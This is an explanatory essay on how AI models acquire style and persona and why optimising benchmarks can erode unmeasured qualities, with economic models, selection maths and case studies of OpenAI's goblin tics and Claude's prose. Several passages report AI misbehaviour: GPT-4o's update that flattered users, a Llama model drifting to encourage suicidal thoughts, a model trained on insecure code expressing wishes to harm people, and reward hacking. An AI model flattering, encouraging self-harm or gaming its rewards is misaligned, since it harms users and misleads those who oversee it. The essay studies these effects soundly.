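# Preserving Style, Persona and Other Unbenchmarked Properties in AI Model Development

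## What style, persona and character are, and how a model acquires them

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies turn these models into chat assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, and revise them often. OpenAI released five major updates to one model, GPT-4o, in about its first year, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

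Developers rely heavily on benchmarks to judge whether a new version of a model is better than the last. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as several hundred math problems with known answers. Benchmark scores show well enough whether a model can do algebra or repair a program, but they show little about how it writes or what sort of speaker it seems to be. Both can change between versions while the scores stay the same. An unbenchmarked property is a quality like these, which people value but no metric in the developer's training or release decisions measures.

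Suppose someone tells two assistants that they are moving $10,000 from a savings account paying 4% into their brother's restaurant, and asks how much interest they will lose in a year. Both answers include $400, so a scoring rule that checks for that number gives both full marks. The first assistant opens with the figure, then warns that the person could lose the whole $10,000, which matters more than the interest, and advises against using money they may need. The second calls the plan a wonderful thing to do for family, sets out the multiplication in bullet points, puts $400 in bold, and spends two paragraphs on the rewards of a family business.

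Style is how a model's text reads: its words, sentences, formatting, length and tone. The bullets, bold type, length and gushing are all part of style. A persona is the consistent speaker that a model's replies suggest, with recognisable traits. One reply is hardly enough to show a persona, but if the second assistant also gushes over tax forms and bug reports, its users will come to see it as a cheerleader. Character is the part of a persona that concerns values and conduct, such as candour or willingness to disagree. In the restaurant case, character shows in whether the assistant mentions that the money might be lost.

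A speaker's style can vary while their persona stays the same. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) defines a persona as the hidden characteristics that persist across one speaker's texts, and gives the example of someone who writes formally at work and casually with friends. This person has one persona, because persona and situation together predict what they do. The definition does require their values to stay the same.

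Other researchers define these concepts differently. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) notes that the field uses "personality", "character", "tone", "style" and "vibe" with overlapping meanings. It counts as a personality trait anything that distinguishes one model's responses from other models' and that people don't usually regard as a capability. This definition is useful for measurement, but it oddly excludes habits that every model shares. In the paper's opening example, a real case similar to the restaurant one, several models correctly spell out the acronym HTTP, but one answers very briefly, others use emojis and bold type, and Claude gives the longest answer.

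Developers can also deliberately change a model's manner while keeping its content roughly the same. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained three small open models to adopt eleven personas, including sarcastic, poetic and loving ones. When asked where to buy steroids, the differently trained versions of one model all declined, but one joked about Arnold Schwarzenegger and another gently suggested healthier approaches. The training had little or no effect on common benchmark scores, so someone looking only at those scores would have had trouble telling the personas apart.

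### Why these properties matter

Style is partly a matter of comfort. A reader who wants one number would rather not search for it under headings. Style matters more to people who use a model to draft letters or fiction, because they use the text itself, and a draft in the wrong voice is bad even if its content is correct.

Users' trust in an assistant depends on its character. If it praises every plan, its praise gives them no information about whether a plan is good. In *Claude's Character* (2024), Anthropic describes training several traits into its Claude 3 models, including a readiness to disagree with views they find mistaken and a refusal to say merely what people want to hear. Anthropic also warns that an engaging model does not necessarily have a good character, and that too strong a desire to be engaging is itself a flaw.

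Style and persona also affect whether a model's advice is safe. In 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than they had a year earlier. A model giving such advice can do harm by validating doubts or urging impulsive action, even if it says nothing false. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) staged a conversation between Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, and a simulated user in emotional distress. As the conversation went on, the model drifted from its usual persona and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. One conversation can't show how often this happens, but a test of isolated questions would probably have missed it.

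### The making of a chat model

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer trains the model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of books, news articles, code and forum threads. To predict a forum thread well, a model needs some representation of the people arguing in it, including how they write and what they want, so it learns to represent many different speakers. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that an assistant's personality comes from this range of speakers. They think post-training (all the training that follows pretraining) refines one character, which they call the Assistant, and that users then mostly interact with that character. They are unsure how complete this account is.

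Some evidence for this comes from models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it handles text. Lu and colleagues recorded these while three models played up to 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. The main dimension along which the roles differed ran from fantastical characters to roles resembling the default assistant. They also compared one model, Gemma 2 27B, before and after post-training and found nearly the same dimensions in both versions. But they fed the pretrained version text that the post-trained one had written, so the result is better evidence of how the pretrained model represents such speakers than of which ones it would produce on its own.

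If the repertoire comes from the text, changing the text may change the persona. Minder and colleagues tested this by inserting short first-person reflections, written to fit a list of values, into about a tenth of the pretraining documents. Some models were trained on the reflections throughout pretraining and others only in its last stage; post-training was identical. On a test of how often a model picks the risky option in moral dilemmas, early exposure beat late exposure by 19 percentage points in the larger experiment, which used models of 3 billion parameters, but by only about 4 points in the smaller one. Late exposure worked as well or better for making models resist attempts to trick them into harmful answers. These models are small by commercial standards, and the benefit shrank when the post-training examples did not match the persona.

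The second step is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. OpenAI uses a broad set of ideal responses written by humans or existing models. The model can copy the style of these examples. If the writers favour bullet points, the model will too, and if an older model wrote the examples, the new model can pick up its habits.

Training on a narrow task can also shift a model's persona in unrelated conversations. Marks and colleagues suggest asking, for each training example, what sort of character would give that answer to that question. Their main example is an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code in reply to ordinary programming requests, and the model then began to express wishes to harm people in unrelated conversations. This wider effect disappeared when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. The code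 was the same, but writing it on request is no sign of malice. Anthropic applies similar reasoning to everyday conduct in *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character it intends Claude to have and is also used in training. A model trained always to recommend professional help, even when that does not serve the person, might generalise to being the kind of entity that puts protecting itself first. Anthropic presents this as a risk and reports no experiment on that rule.

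Reinforcement learning follows. The model writes responses to a prompt, the developer's system scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Each kind of score is a reward signal. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its written guidelines and whether users like the answer, and notes that the signals and their relative weights shape the behaviour that results. In the simplest form the total reward for a response *y* to a prompt *x* is a weighted sum:

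R(x, y) = w₁r₁(x, y) + w₂r₂(x, y) + … + wₙrₙ(x, y)

Each *r* is one signal and each *w* is its weight, though a real system may combine them in a more complicated way. In the restaurant example, both answers earn the full score for correctness. If users like the gushing answer slightly more, and no other signal counts against it, any positive weight on user liking pushes the model towards gushing.

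Many reward signals start as human preference data, in which people pick the better of two responses to the same prompt. Since nobody can read every response that training generates, the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which response people would pick, and uses it to score the responses. Preferences can also come from a model. For Claude 3, Anthropic wrote a list of character traits, then had Claude produce several responses to messages that touched on each trait and rank them by how well they fitted the traits. Anthropic then trained a preference model (another name for a reward model) on the rankings. Its researchers still chose the traits and checked by hand how each one changed the model's behaviour.

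Findeis and colleagues used an LLM judge, a language model that grades or compares other models' outputs, to find which traits go with winning in human preference data. They took 10,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes, and had the judge mark which of two responses showed more of a given trait. Then they compared the marks with the votes, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relation. More structured formatting scored 0.17, greater length 0.16 and factual correctness 0.11. These correlations are weak, and a longer answer may win because it contains more useful information. Still, a reward model trained on such votes might learn to favour length and structured formatting. Replacing the voters with an LLM judge would not obviously help. In a second dataset, GPT-4 Turbo's preferences correlated with length at 0.38, compared with 0.30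 to 0.32 for human experts.

After training, the developer chooses among candidate models. OpenAI tests many small adjustments separately, combines the promising ones into one model and evaluates the result. Adjustments that look harmless alone can interact, as they seem to have done in the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI withdrew within days because it flattered users. The evaluation includes an A/B test, in which a small share of users gets the candidate while the rest keep the current model, and the developer compares thumbs-up rates, side-by-side preferences and usage. Drift, an unintended change in style or persona between versions, can pass this test if users happen to like the new style.

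Candidate models from one family can differ greatly in style, so a company that chooses which one to release also chooses the style its users get. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick while an experimental version competed on Chatbot Arena. Findeis and colleagues compared the two on the same prompts and found that the arena version was more verbose almost every time (0.97 on their scale) and more enthusiastic nearly as consistently (0.95).

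The system prompt is the last place to intervene before release. It is a set of instructions that the company or an outside developer places ahead of every conversation, for example to request shorter answers or a warmer tone. It is easy to edit, but it changes a model's output less than post-training does, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the public safety report on that model. Users can adjust the style further. OpenAI sets its defaults in the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls its "formal framework for model behavior." According to OpenAI's summary, one chapter describes a warm and empathetic conversational style and another covers formatting. Context can override some of these defaults without an explicit instruction. In an example from the February 2025 version, a user who asks for a realistic pirate thereby lifts the guideline against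 swearing (OpenAI, 2025).

A model's persona can still change after release. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training only loosely tethers a model to its Assistant persona. The models they tested stayed in that persona when answering coding and how-to questions, but tended to drift from it in response to emotional disclosures and questions about how they work.

### Unmeasured, measured and launch-blocking properties

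A property is unbenchmarked because of how a developer treats it, and the developer can change that. In some cases the developer never measures the property. OpenAI recounts in *Where the goblins came from* (2026) that its models from GPT-5.1 onwards picked up a habit of mentioning goblins, and that no failing evaluation revealed it. In other cases the developer measures the property without basing decisions on the result. In spring 2025 OpenAI had evaluations for hallucination (confident invention) and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block launches. Its launch-blocking evaluations, which stop a release if the model fails them, were mostly about direct harm by malicious users.

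A property that outsiders can measure is still unbenchmarked at a company that ignores the measurement. Findeis and colleagues, for example, can score enthusiasm in any public model, but a company may not use the score. A rule for blocking launches also doesn't strictly need a number. In May 2025, OpenAI promised to hold back launches over personality problems based on qualitative as well as quantitative evidence.

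Of these properties, flattery has moved furthest from being untested to being measured. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk before the April 2025 update, but no test in the release process tracked it. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised to add such tests and to treat this kind of behaviour as a reason to block a launch. By August it was scoring responses for flattery and using the score as a reward signal in training GPT-5. OpenAI reported that the score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the new default model on a fixed set of test conversations, and that in early A/B tests flattery was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. The report gives no score that would have stopped the launch, so it is stronger evidence that OpenAI now trains against flattery than that flattery can block a release.

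Similarly, emotional reliance on the chatbot was a research topic outside the release process in May 2025, but by October OpenAI had built an evaluation set for it, with language models as the graders.

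## Why optimising what is measured can erode what is not

In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation but could not do so directly, so many tried to steer the money supply. Each country tended to target the measure of money that had so far kept the steadiest relationship with national income, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown looked worst for the targeted measures. That year the British economist Charles Goodhart told a conference in Sydney that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." In *Goodhart's law* (2018), an encyclopedia entry, Goodhart recalls that he meant this as a humorous aside and based it on a few observations rather than deeper analysis.

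The American psychologist Donald Campbell came to much the same view of schools and public programmes at about the same time. He thought that test scores could be good indicators of achievement under normal teaching, but that once they became the goal, they lost this value and distorted the teaching. In one of his examples, contractors who were paid by their pupils' gains on a test taught the answers to particular test items. In another, from Soviet industry, a nail factory would make the largest nails if its target was total weight and the smallest if its target was the number of nails. The best-known wording of the idea came later, in *'Improving ratings'*, a paper on the auditing of British universities by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (1997): "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

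Strathern's sentence describes a measure that no longer shows what it used to. Campbell also claimed that the activity being measured gets worse, a claim that matters more for style and persona. A benchmark can still measure mathematics accurately while the prose of the models that score best on it gets worse.

In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (2023), Hennessy and Goodhart apply Goodhart's law to prediction models that people game by altering their own details. A language model's style can change without such gaming, because training adjusts the model in whatever way raises the score, and this may also change how it writes.

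None of these sayings specify when they apply, so they can't be used to predict whether a particular benchmark will damage a particular model's writing. Economists and computer scientists have tried to work out the conditions. They often call the measure a proxy, because it stands in for what someone actually wants. *On the strength of goodhart's law*, by Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, describes recent efforts to distinguish cases where optimising a proxy helps the real goal from cases where it harms it.

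### Rewarding one task out of two

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom asked how an employer should pay someone whose job has several parts when only some are easy to measure. They begin with a proposal to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills on the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. Both could be right, because incentive pay affects how hard people work and how they divide their effort.

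In the mathematical version, a worker puts effort t₁ into a task that the employer can measure and t₂ into one that the employer can't, at a personal cost C(t₁, t₂). The employer pays a fixed wage plus a rate α for each unit of measured output. If the measurement is exact, the best rate is

α = B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂

B₁ and B₂ are what the employer gains from a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, respectively. C₂₂ is how quickly extra effort on the unmeasured task gets harder, and C₁₂ is how much effort on one task makes the other harder. Suppose B₁, B₂ and C₂₂ all equal 1. If the tasks do not affect each other, C₁₂ is 0 and the employer should pay the full rate of 1 for the measured task. If C₁₂ is 0.5, each extra unit of effort on the measured task displaces half a unit on the other, and the best rate falls to 0.5. If the tasks help each other and C₁₂ is −0.5, the best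 rate rises to 1.5, because paying for the measured task also increases effort on the unmeasured one.

The best bonus for measured work can even be zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a building contractor whose client can check whether the work finishes on time but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail. The contractor will do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how it is divided between speed and care. Any bonus for speed, however small, then leads the contractor to put all the work into speed, because an hour of care is just as hard and earns no bonus. If the job is worthless without some care, the client does best to pay a fixed wage with no bonus.

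This analysis fits a language model's developer better than the model itself, which earns no wages and does not get tired. Researchers have limited time, and so do the people who write and grade training examples. A team whose success depends on a coding score will probably spend its time on coding, as seems to have happened with GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model whose writing suffered. A developer can respond by rewarding the score less, or by giving someone separate responsibility for style. Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly recommend that firms put easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, and use strong incentives only in the first. This separation is harder within a single chat model, which uses the same parameters to write code and condolence letters.

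### Optimising an incomplete proxy

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when a machine optimises a proxy that leaves something out. It describes the state of the world by L attributes, and a person's utility, U, rises whenever any of them rises. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute has a lowest possible value, or floor. The designer gives the machine a proxy that depends on only J of the attributes, where J is less than L, and the machine keeps raising the proxy as far as it can.

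Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could raise the score by lowering that attribute slightly and spending the freed resources on something the proxy includes, so the process would not have settled.

An attribute can fall to its floor without disaster, since the floor may be tolerable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives the condition for serious harm. For every level of utility, the set of possible states at least that good must be compact, which roughly means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level. If this condition holds, optimising any incomplete proxy with any algorithm eventually drives utility down to any given level, provided that some omitted attribute has a low enough floor. The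 condition is also necessary, because without it a machine can push some incomplete proxy to its limit while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" describes a recommendation system whose designers value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diverse content and the well-being of the community, but reward only the first two. As the system optimises those two, its overall utility to the designers rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly. The same thing happens when any other two of the four are rewarded instead.

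Suppose a developer has ten units of effort to divide between a benchmark, b, and style, s, and the value to the user is √b + √s. Because of the square roots, the first unit put into either adds more value than the tenth.

| Effort on benchmark | Effort on style | Value to user |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

A developer who starts in the first row and looks only at the benchmark will move down the table, because the benchmark improves at every step. The user gains until the even split and loses after that. The user loses 0.84 from the last unit moved, more than from the previous four combined (0.47), because that move removes the only remaining effort on style.

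The harm in this example is limited because effort on style can't fall below zero and even the worst row has some value. The example therefore matches the first theorem but not the second, in which losses are unlimited.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show how a proxy can remain useful. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the change in utility for each unit of resource spent on it. Their third theorem shows that rewarding the most sensitive attributes improves utility, at least for small changes, as long as the machine does not waste resources. The designer has to update the proxy as the sensitivities change. In the first row of the table, the sensitivity is 0.35 for the benchmark and 0.18 for style, so more work on the benchmark is worthwhile. The two are equal when the split reaches five and five, and the developer should then stop pushing the benchmark alone. Another remedy is to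 hold the omitted attributes fixed, so that any gain in a suitably designed proxy is a real gain. This is hard to arrange when nobody has a full list of what the proxy omits.

### How well the assumptions fit model training

The theorems assume that the proxy leaves something out, which fits any unbenchmarked property. But some reward signals depend on style without measuring its quality, and the theorems do not cover this case directly. Chatbot Arena voters, for instance, slightly favour longer answers, so style affects the score in a way that may not match what users want.

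Assuming limited resources is realistic for staff time, training compute and the length of a reply, but less obviously so for what a model can learn. A model that improves at algebra does not clearly have to get worse at dialogue, and developers often have a larger budget for the next version than for the last.

Users also probably do not always want more of every attribute. Warmth and detail are welcome up to a point and then become irritating. Defining the attribute as how well the tone suits the reader would avoid this problem, but that is much harder to score.

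Complete optimisation is the weakest assumption. Developers stop training at some point and revise their rewards between versions. Many also use a KL penalty, a training term that discourages a model's output probabilities from moving away from those of a reference model. So training may well stop near the top of the curve, or before it.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) conclude that, under their assumptions, almost any fixed objective based on outcomes leads to catastrophe if the system pursuing it is capable enough. Limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount avoids this and also produces valuable results. They add that most known cases of reward hacking, where a system exploits a loophole in its objective, are benign, and that designers can typically fix them by changing the objective. Bad prose from a chatbot is far less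 serious than the catastrophes they describe, but their work supports the idea that a flawed objective can be useful when optimised moderately and harmful when optimised to an extreme.

Benchmarks protect style to some extent, because a model whose writing became unintelligible would start to fail its coding tests and lose votes. They protect much less against dull or mannered writing, which can still contain the right answer. It seems reasonable to conclude from the theorems that training can go past the point where it helps users, but not that a model's prose will get worse without limit.

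### Choosing the best-scoring candidate

Style can also decline because of how a developer chooses which candidate to release, even when work on benchmarks takes no effort away from style. Suppose a developer releases whichever of 20 candidates has the highest benchmark score. If the scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the highest will on average be about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. A standard deviation is a typical candidate's distance from the mean.

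Now suppose that readers could score each candidate's style as well, and that these scores also follow a bell curve. The developer never looks at them. The expected change in style is then

expected change in style = 1.87 × ρ

where ρ is the correlation between style and benchmark score among the candidates. With a correlation of 0, the expected change is zero. With a correlation of −0.3, which is fairly weak, style falls by 0.56 standard deviations. With +0.3 it rises by the same amount.

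The loss can build up over generations. Suppose the developer makes 20 new versions of the winner, picks the best scorer again, and does this for five generations in all. If each generation brings fresh variation of the same size and the correlation stays at −0.3, the total expected loss is about 2.8 standard deviations. The final model would write worse than about 99.7% of the original candidates, even though nobody preferred bad writing. The loss would stop if the candidates in later generations all wrote alike, because choosing among them would no longer affect writing quality.

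Style can also get worse by chance. When the correlation is zero, the developer is in effect picking a style at random. Style then moves by roughly one standard deviation per generation and is as likely to improve as to get worse. These changes partly cancel out, but after five generations the typical distance from the starting point is still about 2.2 standard deviations. The final model has a nearly one in five chance of being more than two standard deviations worse than the first. Its users would have good reason to complain, but they would be wrong to conclude that benchmarks and good prose are in conflict.

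The opposite mistake is just as easy to make, because style improves in about 28% of single generations even with a correlation of −0.3. One good or bad release is therefore weak evidence about the correlation, and a developer would need style scores for many candidates to estimate it.

Choosing from more candidates increases the loss, but only slowly. The best of 1,000 lies about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so at a correlation of −0.3 the expected loss in style is 0.97 standard deviations, less than twice the loss with 20 candidates. Reinforcement learning can go further because it changes the model rather than choosing among existing versions.

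### When to expect decay

These arguments predict that style will decay when the developer optimises a score hard and the score conflicts with style. The two may conflict because they compete for staff time and training data, or because they are negatively correlated among the candidate models. Competition can itself produce such a correlation. For example, a candidate trained on more mathematics and less fiction than another may well score higher and write worse.

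If raising benchmark scores doesn't conflict with preserving an unmeasured property, these arguments imply only that the property will drift randomly. This may be the more common case for persona, since the personas that Maiya and colleagues trained into small models barely affected benchmark scores. But they did not measure how persona and benchmark scores correlate across a company's release candidates.

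If good writing and high scores go together, selecting on the score should improve style. Many people would say it does, since more capable models also write better. A large model certainly writes better than a tiny one, and the skills plausibly overlap, since keeping track of a long argument helps with both a proof and an essay. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, C₁₂ would be negative, so rewarding the benchmark would also improve style.

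But this objection succeeds only if the correlation holds among the candidates the developer is choosing between, not just across all models. Adults are taller than children and know more words, but an employer who hired the tallest adult applicants would not get people with larger vocabularies. Similarly, better pretraining may improve both mathematics and prose from one generation of models to the next, while the candidates that are best at mathematics within a generation may write slightly worse prose.

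Both effects can operate at once. Suppose better pretraining raises style by 0.8 standard deviations per generation and selection lowers it by 0.56. Users would see the writing improve by 0.24 per generation, or 1.2 over five generations. Without the loss from selection, it would have improved by 4.0. The objection would be correct about what users see, but selection on the benchmark would still have removed most of the possible gain. The earlier example with ten units of effort gives a similar result. If the developer doubles its effort to 20 units but spends all of them on the benchmark, the value to the user is √20, or 4.47, the same as an even split of ten units provided.

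The objection also needs evidence from a measure of writing that the developer did not train on. If the developer used user votes as a reward signal, a new model that wins more votes for its writing may have become better only at winning votes, not at writing.

Finally, the link between capability and good writing would have to hold while the developer optimises for benchmark scores. Goodhart's central banks also started with a relationship that was reliable until they used it. A model that scores higher because it understands requests better will probably also write better letters, but there is less reason to expect this of a model that gains its last few points by practising the format of one test.

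## How rewards meant for one purpose change the way a model writes

A model's style can go wrong even when the developer rewards style. Reinforcement learning makes everything in a high-scoring response more likely, including words that had little to do with why it scored well. The habits it builds can also appear in conversations where the reward never applied. OpenAI found both effects when it investigated why its models kept mentioning goblins. An Anthropic engineer has explained the decline in Claude's prose in 2026 differently, saying the model had too much practice writing for other models.

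### The goblin investigation

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI responded by checking it for tics, meaning words or constructions that a model uses far more often than human writers do. A safety researcher had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times and asked for them to be included in the check. OpenAI found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. It did not find this especially alarming at the time, perhaps because both words were still rare.

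GPT-5.4 brought a bigger increase a few months later. This time OpenAI noticed that mentions of the creatures were concentrated among users who had picked "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. In the system prompt for Nerdy, OpenAI asked for an enthusiastic, playful mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. If the model had picked up the habit from an internet fashion, the mentions should have been spread more evenly.

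The prompt explained some of this, since it encourages whimsy. But mentions also seemed to increase from one release to the next, so OpenAI suspected its training. It used Codex, its coding tool, to examine responses that models had written during reinforcement learning. For each task, it compared how the reward signals scored responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with how they scored responses containing neither. The signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score responses with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

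That figure counts datasets, so it doesn't show how much higher the scores were. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the goblins from that of other features of the same responses. A response that contains a goblin is probably more playful throughout, and the reward may have favoured the playfulness. Training produces more goblins either way if playful responses score well and many of them contain goblins.

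The harder question was why the habit also appeared without the Nerdy prompt, given that OpenAI applied the reward only with it. OpenAI tracked mentions over the course of training under both conditions and found that they rose by nearly the same relative proportion. A little notation helps here. Call the rate of goblin mentions without the prompt *s*, and let *k* be the number of times more frequent they are with it:

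rate without the prompt = s

rate with the prompt = k × s

If training had raised only *k*, users outside Nerdy would have seen no change. A similar proportional rise in both rates means that *k* hardly moved and *s* went up. Suppose *k* is 78 and *s* triples from 1 mention in 10,000 responses to 3. The Nerdy rate then rises from 78 in 10,000 to 234. Goblins are still 78 times as common in Nerdy as elsewhere, but all other users now see them three times as often too.

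OpenAI cautiously concludes that the wider habit came from the Nerdy training. The cleanest test would be to train the same model with and without the Nerdy reward, but OpenAI reports no such run. Another reward could in principle have raised the ordinary rate too. Still, the audit found one signal that clearly favoured these words, which is much more specific evidence than developers usually offer about a change in style.

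### How a tic gets back into the training data

Reinforcement learning was only the first half of the process. Researchers call the responses that a model writes during this stage rollouts, and a developer may later reuse some of them as examples for supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI describes a loop that runs as follows:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded responses contain goblins.
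3. The model therefore mentions goblins more often in its rollouts.
4. The developer puts some of those rollouts into the fine-tuning data.
5. The model learns to imitate them and becomes even more inclined to mention goblins.

The fourth step matters most because after it the model copies the odd words along with the good answers, so the tic can persist without a reward.

Whether the loop grows or dies out depends on two quantities. Suppose reinforcement learning multiplies the rate of a tic by *g*, and a share *m* of the next model's fine-tuning examples are rollouts from the current one. The remaining examples come from people who never mention goblins. If the next model simply reproduces the rate in its examples, then

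next model's starting rate = m × g × current model's starting rate

If *g* is 3 and *m* is one half, 10 mentions per 10,000 responses become 15 in the next model and about 23 in the one after. If the developer then removes the reward, *g* falls to 1 and the rate halves with each generation. The next model or two will still have some of the tic unless someone also removes the affected examples from the data. OpenAI has not published *g* or *m*, and real training is more complicated than this calculation.

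The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin", as one would expect from the loop. Further investigation found that "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" were tics of the same kind, which a developer counting only "goblin" would have missed. Most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

### Why GPT-5.5 kept the habit

GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI had found the cause. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. By then the habit did not depend on the prompt. OpenAI does not say how much of it came from the reward and how much from the recycled examples.

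OpenAI had retired Nerdy in mid-March, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned goblins less often. Most of the goblins had appeared under that prompt, but withdrawing it did not retrain the model. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins, so that training would no longer reinforce them, and filtered out data containing creature words, so that models would not learn the habit from earlier outputs. Both changes are sensible, but OpenAI's account includes no figures from a model trained entirely after them.

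OpenAI employees testing GPT-5.5 in Codex noticed the goblins at once, and as a quicker fix the company added a line to the tool's built-in instructions. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the line began "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" and made an exception when they were clearly relevant. The line suppresses the words without removing the model's tendency to use them. OpenAI also published a short command that lets users delete the goblin instructions.

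The instruction and the data filter both target specific words, but the original complaint was about overfamiliarity. The goblins were one symptom of it, and a model can be overfamiliar without mentioning goblins or other creatures.

### Claude's prose after Opus 4.6

Claude's users complained more vaguely in 2026 that its writing had become tiring to read. On 23 September the Chinese technology news site IT之家 reported an explanation from Jackson Kernion, an Anthropic engineer who works on fine-tuning Claude. Kernion said Opus 4.6 had been the last Anthropic model to write really well because work on later models had concentrated more on mathematics and code. He said the later models had also trained heavily on writing technical explanations for other AI models, and that this was the main source of the peculiar style users call "Claudeish".

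Kernion reasons that a language model has a far larger working memory than a person and picks up subtler information, so an explanation that suits a model can seem to a human reader like too many facts packed together. Some rewards favour text that helps a model understand, while others favour text that people find easy to follow. He argues that the more a developer trains on mathematics and code, the more it has to reward readable explanations to compensate.

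The report does not describe the training exercises. In a simple version, one model might explain a software bug and a second model might try to fix it, with a reward if the fix works. Suppose the reward also subtracts 0.005 for every word, and the first model cuts its explanation from 60 words to 30.

| Reader | Chance of success with 60 words | Chance of success with 30 words | Saving from fewer words | Change in reward |
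|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.15 | +0.13 |
| Person | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.15 | −0.15 |

With a model as the reader, training favours the cut. With a person as the reader, it would favour the longer version.

These numbers are invented, but they show a gap in the explanation. If extra words don't reduce the reward, the cut lowers the reward with both readers, so training wouldn't favor it. A reader who tolerates dense text only makes it easier for the model to write that way. Something else has to encourage density, such as a penalty for length, a limit on how much text fits into the model's memory, or a real advantage of dense text for readers that are models. Kernion reportedly leans towards the last explanation.

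Kernion thinks that Anthropic found a better balance in Opus 5.5, which it released on 22 September. He said he had not been this satisfied with a model's writing since Opus 4.6, but he did not claim that Opus 5.5 writes better than Opus 4.6. The main sections of Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) cover performance, cost and safety. Kernion is in a much better position than outsiders to know what went into the training, but his public explanation is short and includes no data.

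### What users noticed and what outsiders guessed

Users were complaining months before Kernion's statement, and their descriptions don't all match it. In June 2026, a Claude user writing at slhck.info sorted the problems into three levels. The first is stock phrases, such as "It's not X, it's Y". The second is compressed half-sentences full of stacked nouns and jargon, such as "Cap the study-lifecycle handlers so a hung study can't wedge the deep-link…". The third is failing to account for what the reader knows. For example, when asked to revise a report, Claude marks findings as "Retracted" for people who never saw the first version.

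Kernion's account fits the second level well. It may also fit the third, since a model given both versions of the report can work out what changed. The account does little to explain the stock phrases. "It's not X, it's Y" takes more words than saying Y, so pressure to write densely should make it rarer.

The same user guessed that the third habit comes from reinforcement learning on code edits, where a change makes sense when seen next to the old version. This is plausible, but the only evidence for it comes from watching Claude work. According to the post, the compressed style also gets worse the longer Claude has been reasoning or using tools on its own, which would fit with Claude having learned the style while writing for models.

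The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5 Is Highly Capable, But Is No Mythos*, reported that an unusually large number of people disliked talking to Opus 5. They complained of repeated tics and endless, overly complex sentences, and some found the model argumentative. He dated the trend to Opus 4.7 and 4.8, the same turning point that Kernion's statement implies. He speculated that Anthropic had trained Opus 5 mainly as a subagent, a model that does a bounded task for another model and reports back. A subagent usually writes for another model, so his guess is close to Kernion's explanation, although he was trying to explain the model's personality as much as its prose.

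Another guess, raised by cmart (2026) in *Why is Anthropic's public writing style so unlike Claude's?*, is that Claude's voice emerged from millions of small choices in which someone preferred one sentence to another. He doubted it, because centuries of readers choosing their favourite authors did not push the written record in Claude's direction. Voters also like long, formatted answers, so their preferences are an unlikely source of compressed half-sentences, though they could more easily have produced the catchphrases. While cmart describes "short punchy sentences", thezvi's readers complain of overly complex ones, so "Claude's style" may well be several habits with separate causes.

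Some complaints had nothing to do with how Anthropic trained its models. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) traced a month of reports of worse responses to three product changes, which the company said it had resolved by 20 April. The changes did not affect the API, the service outside developers use to access Claude. A user who found Claude worse that spring may have noticed one of these faults, so complaints from that period are poor evidence about training.

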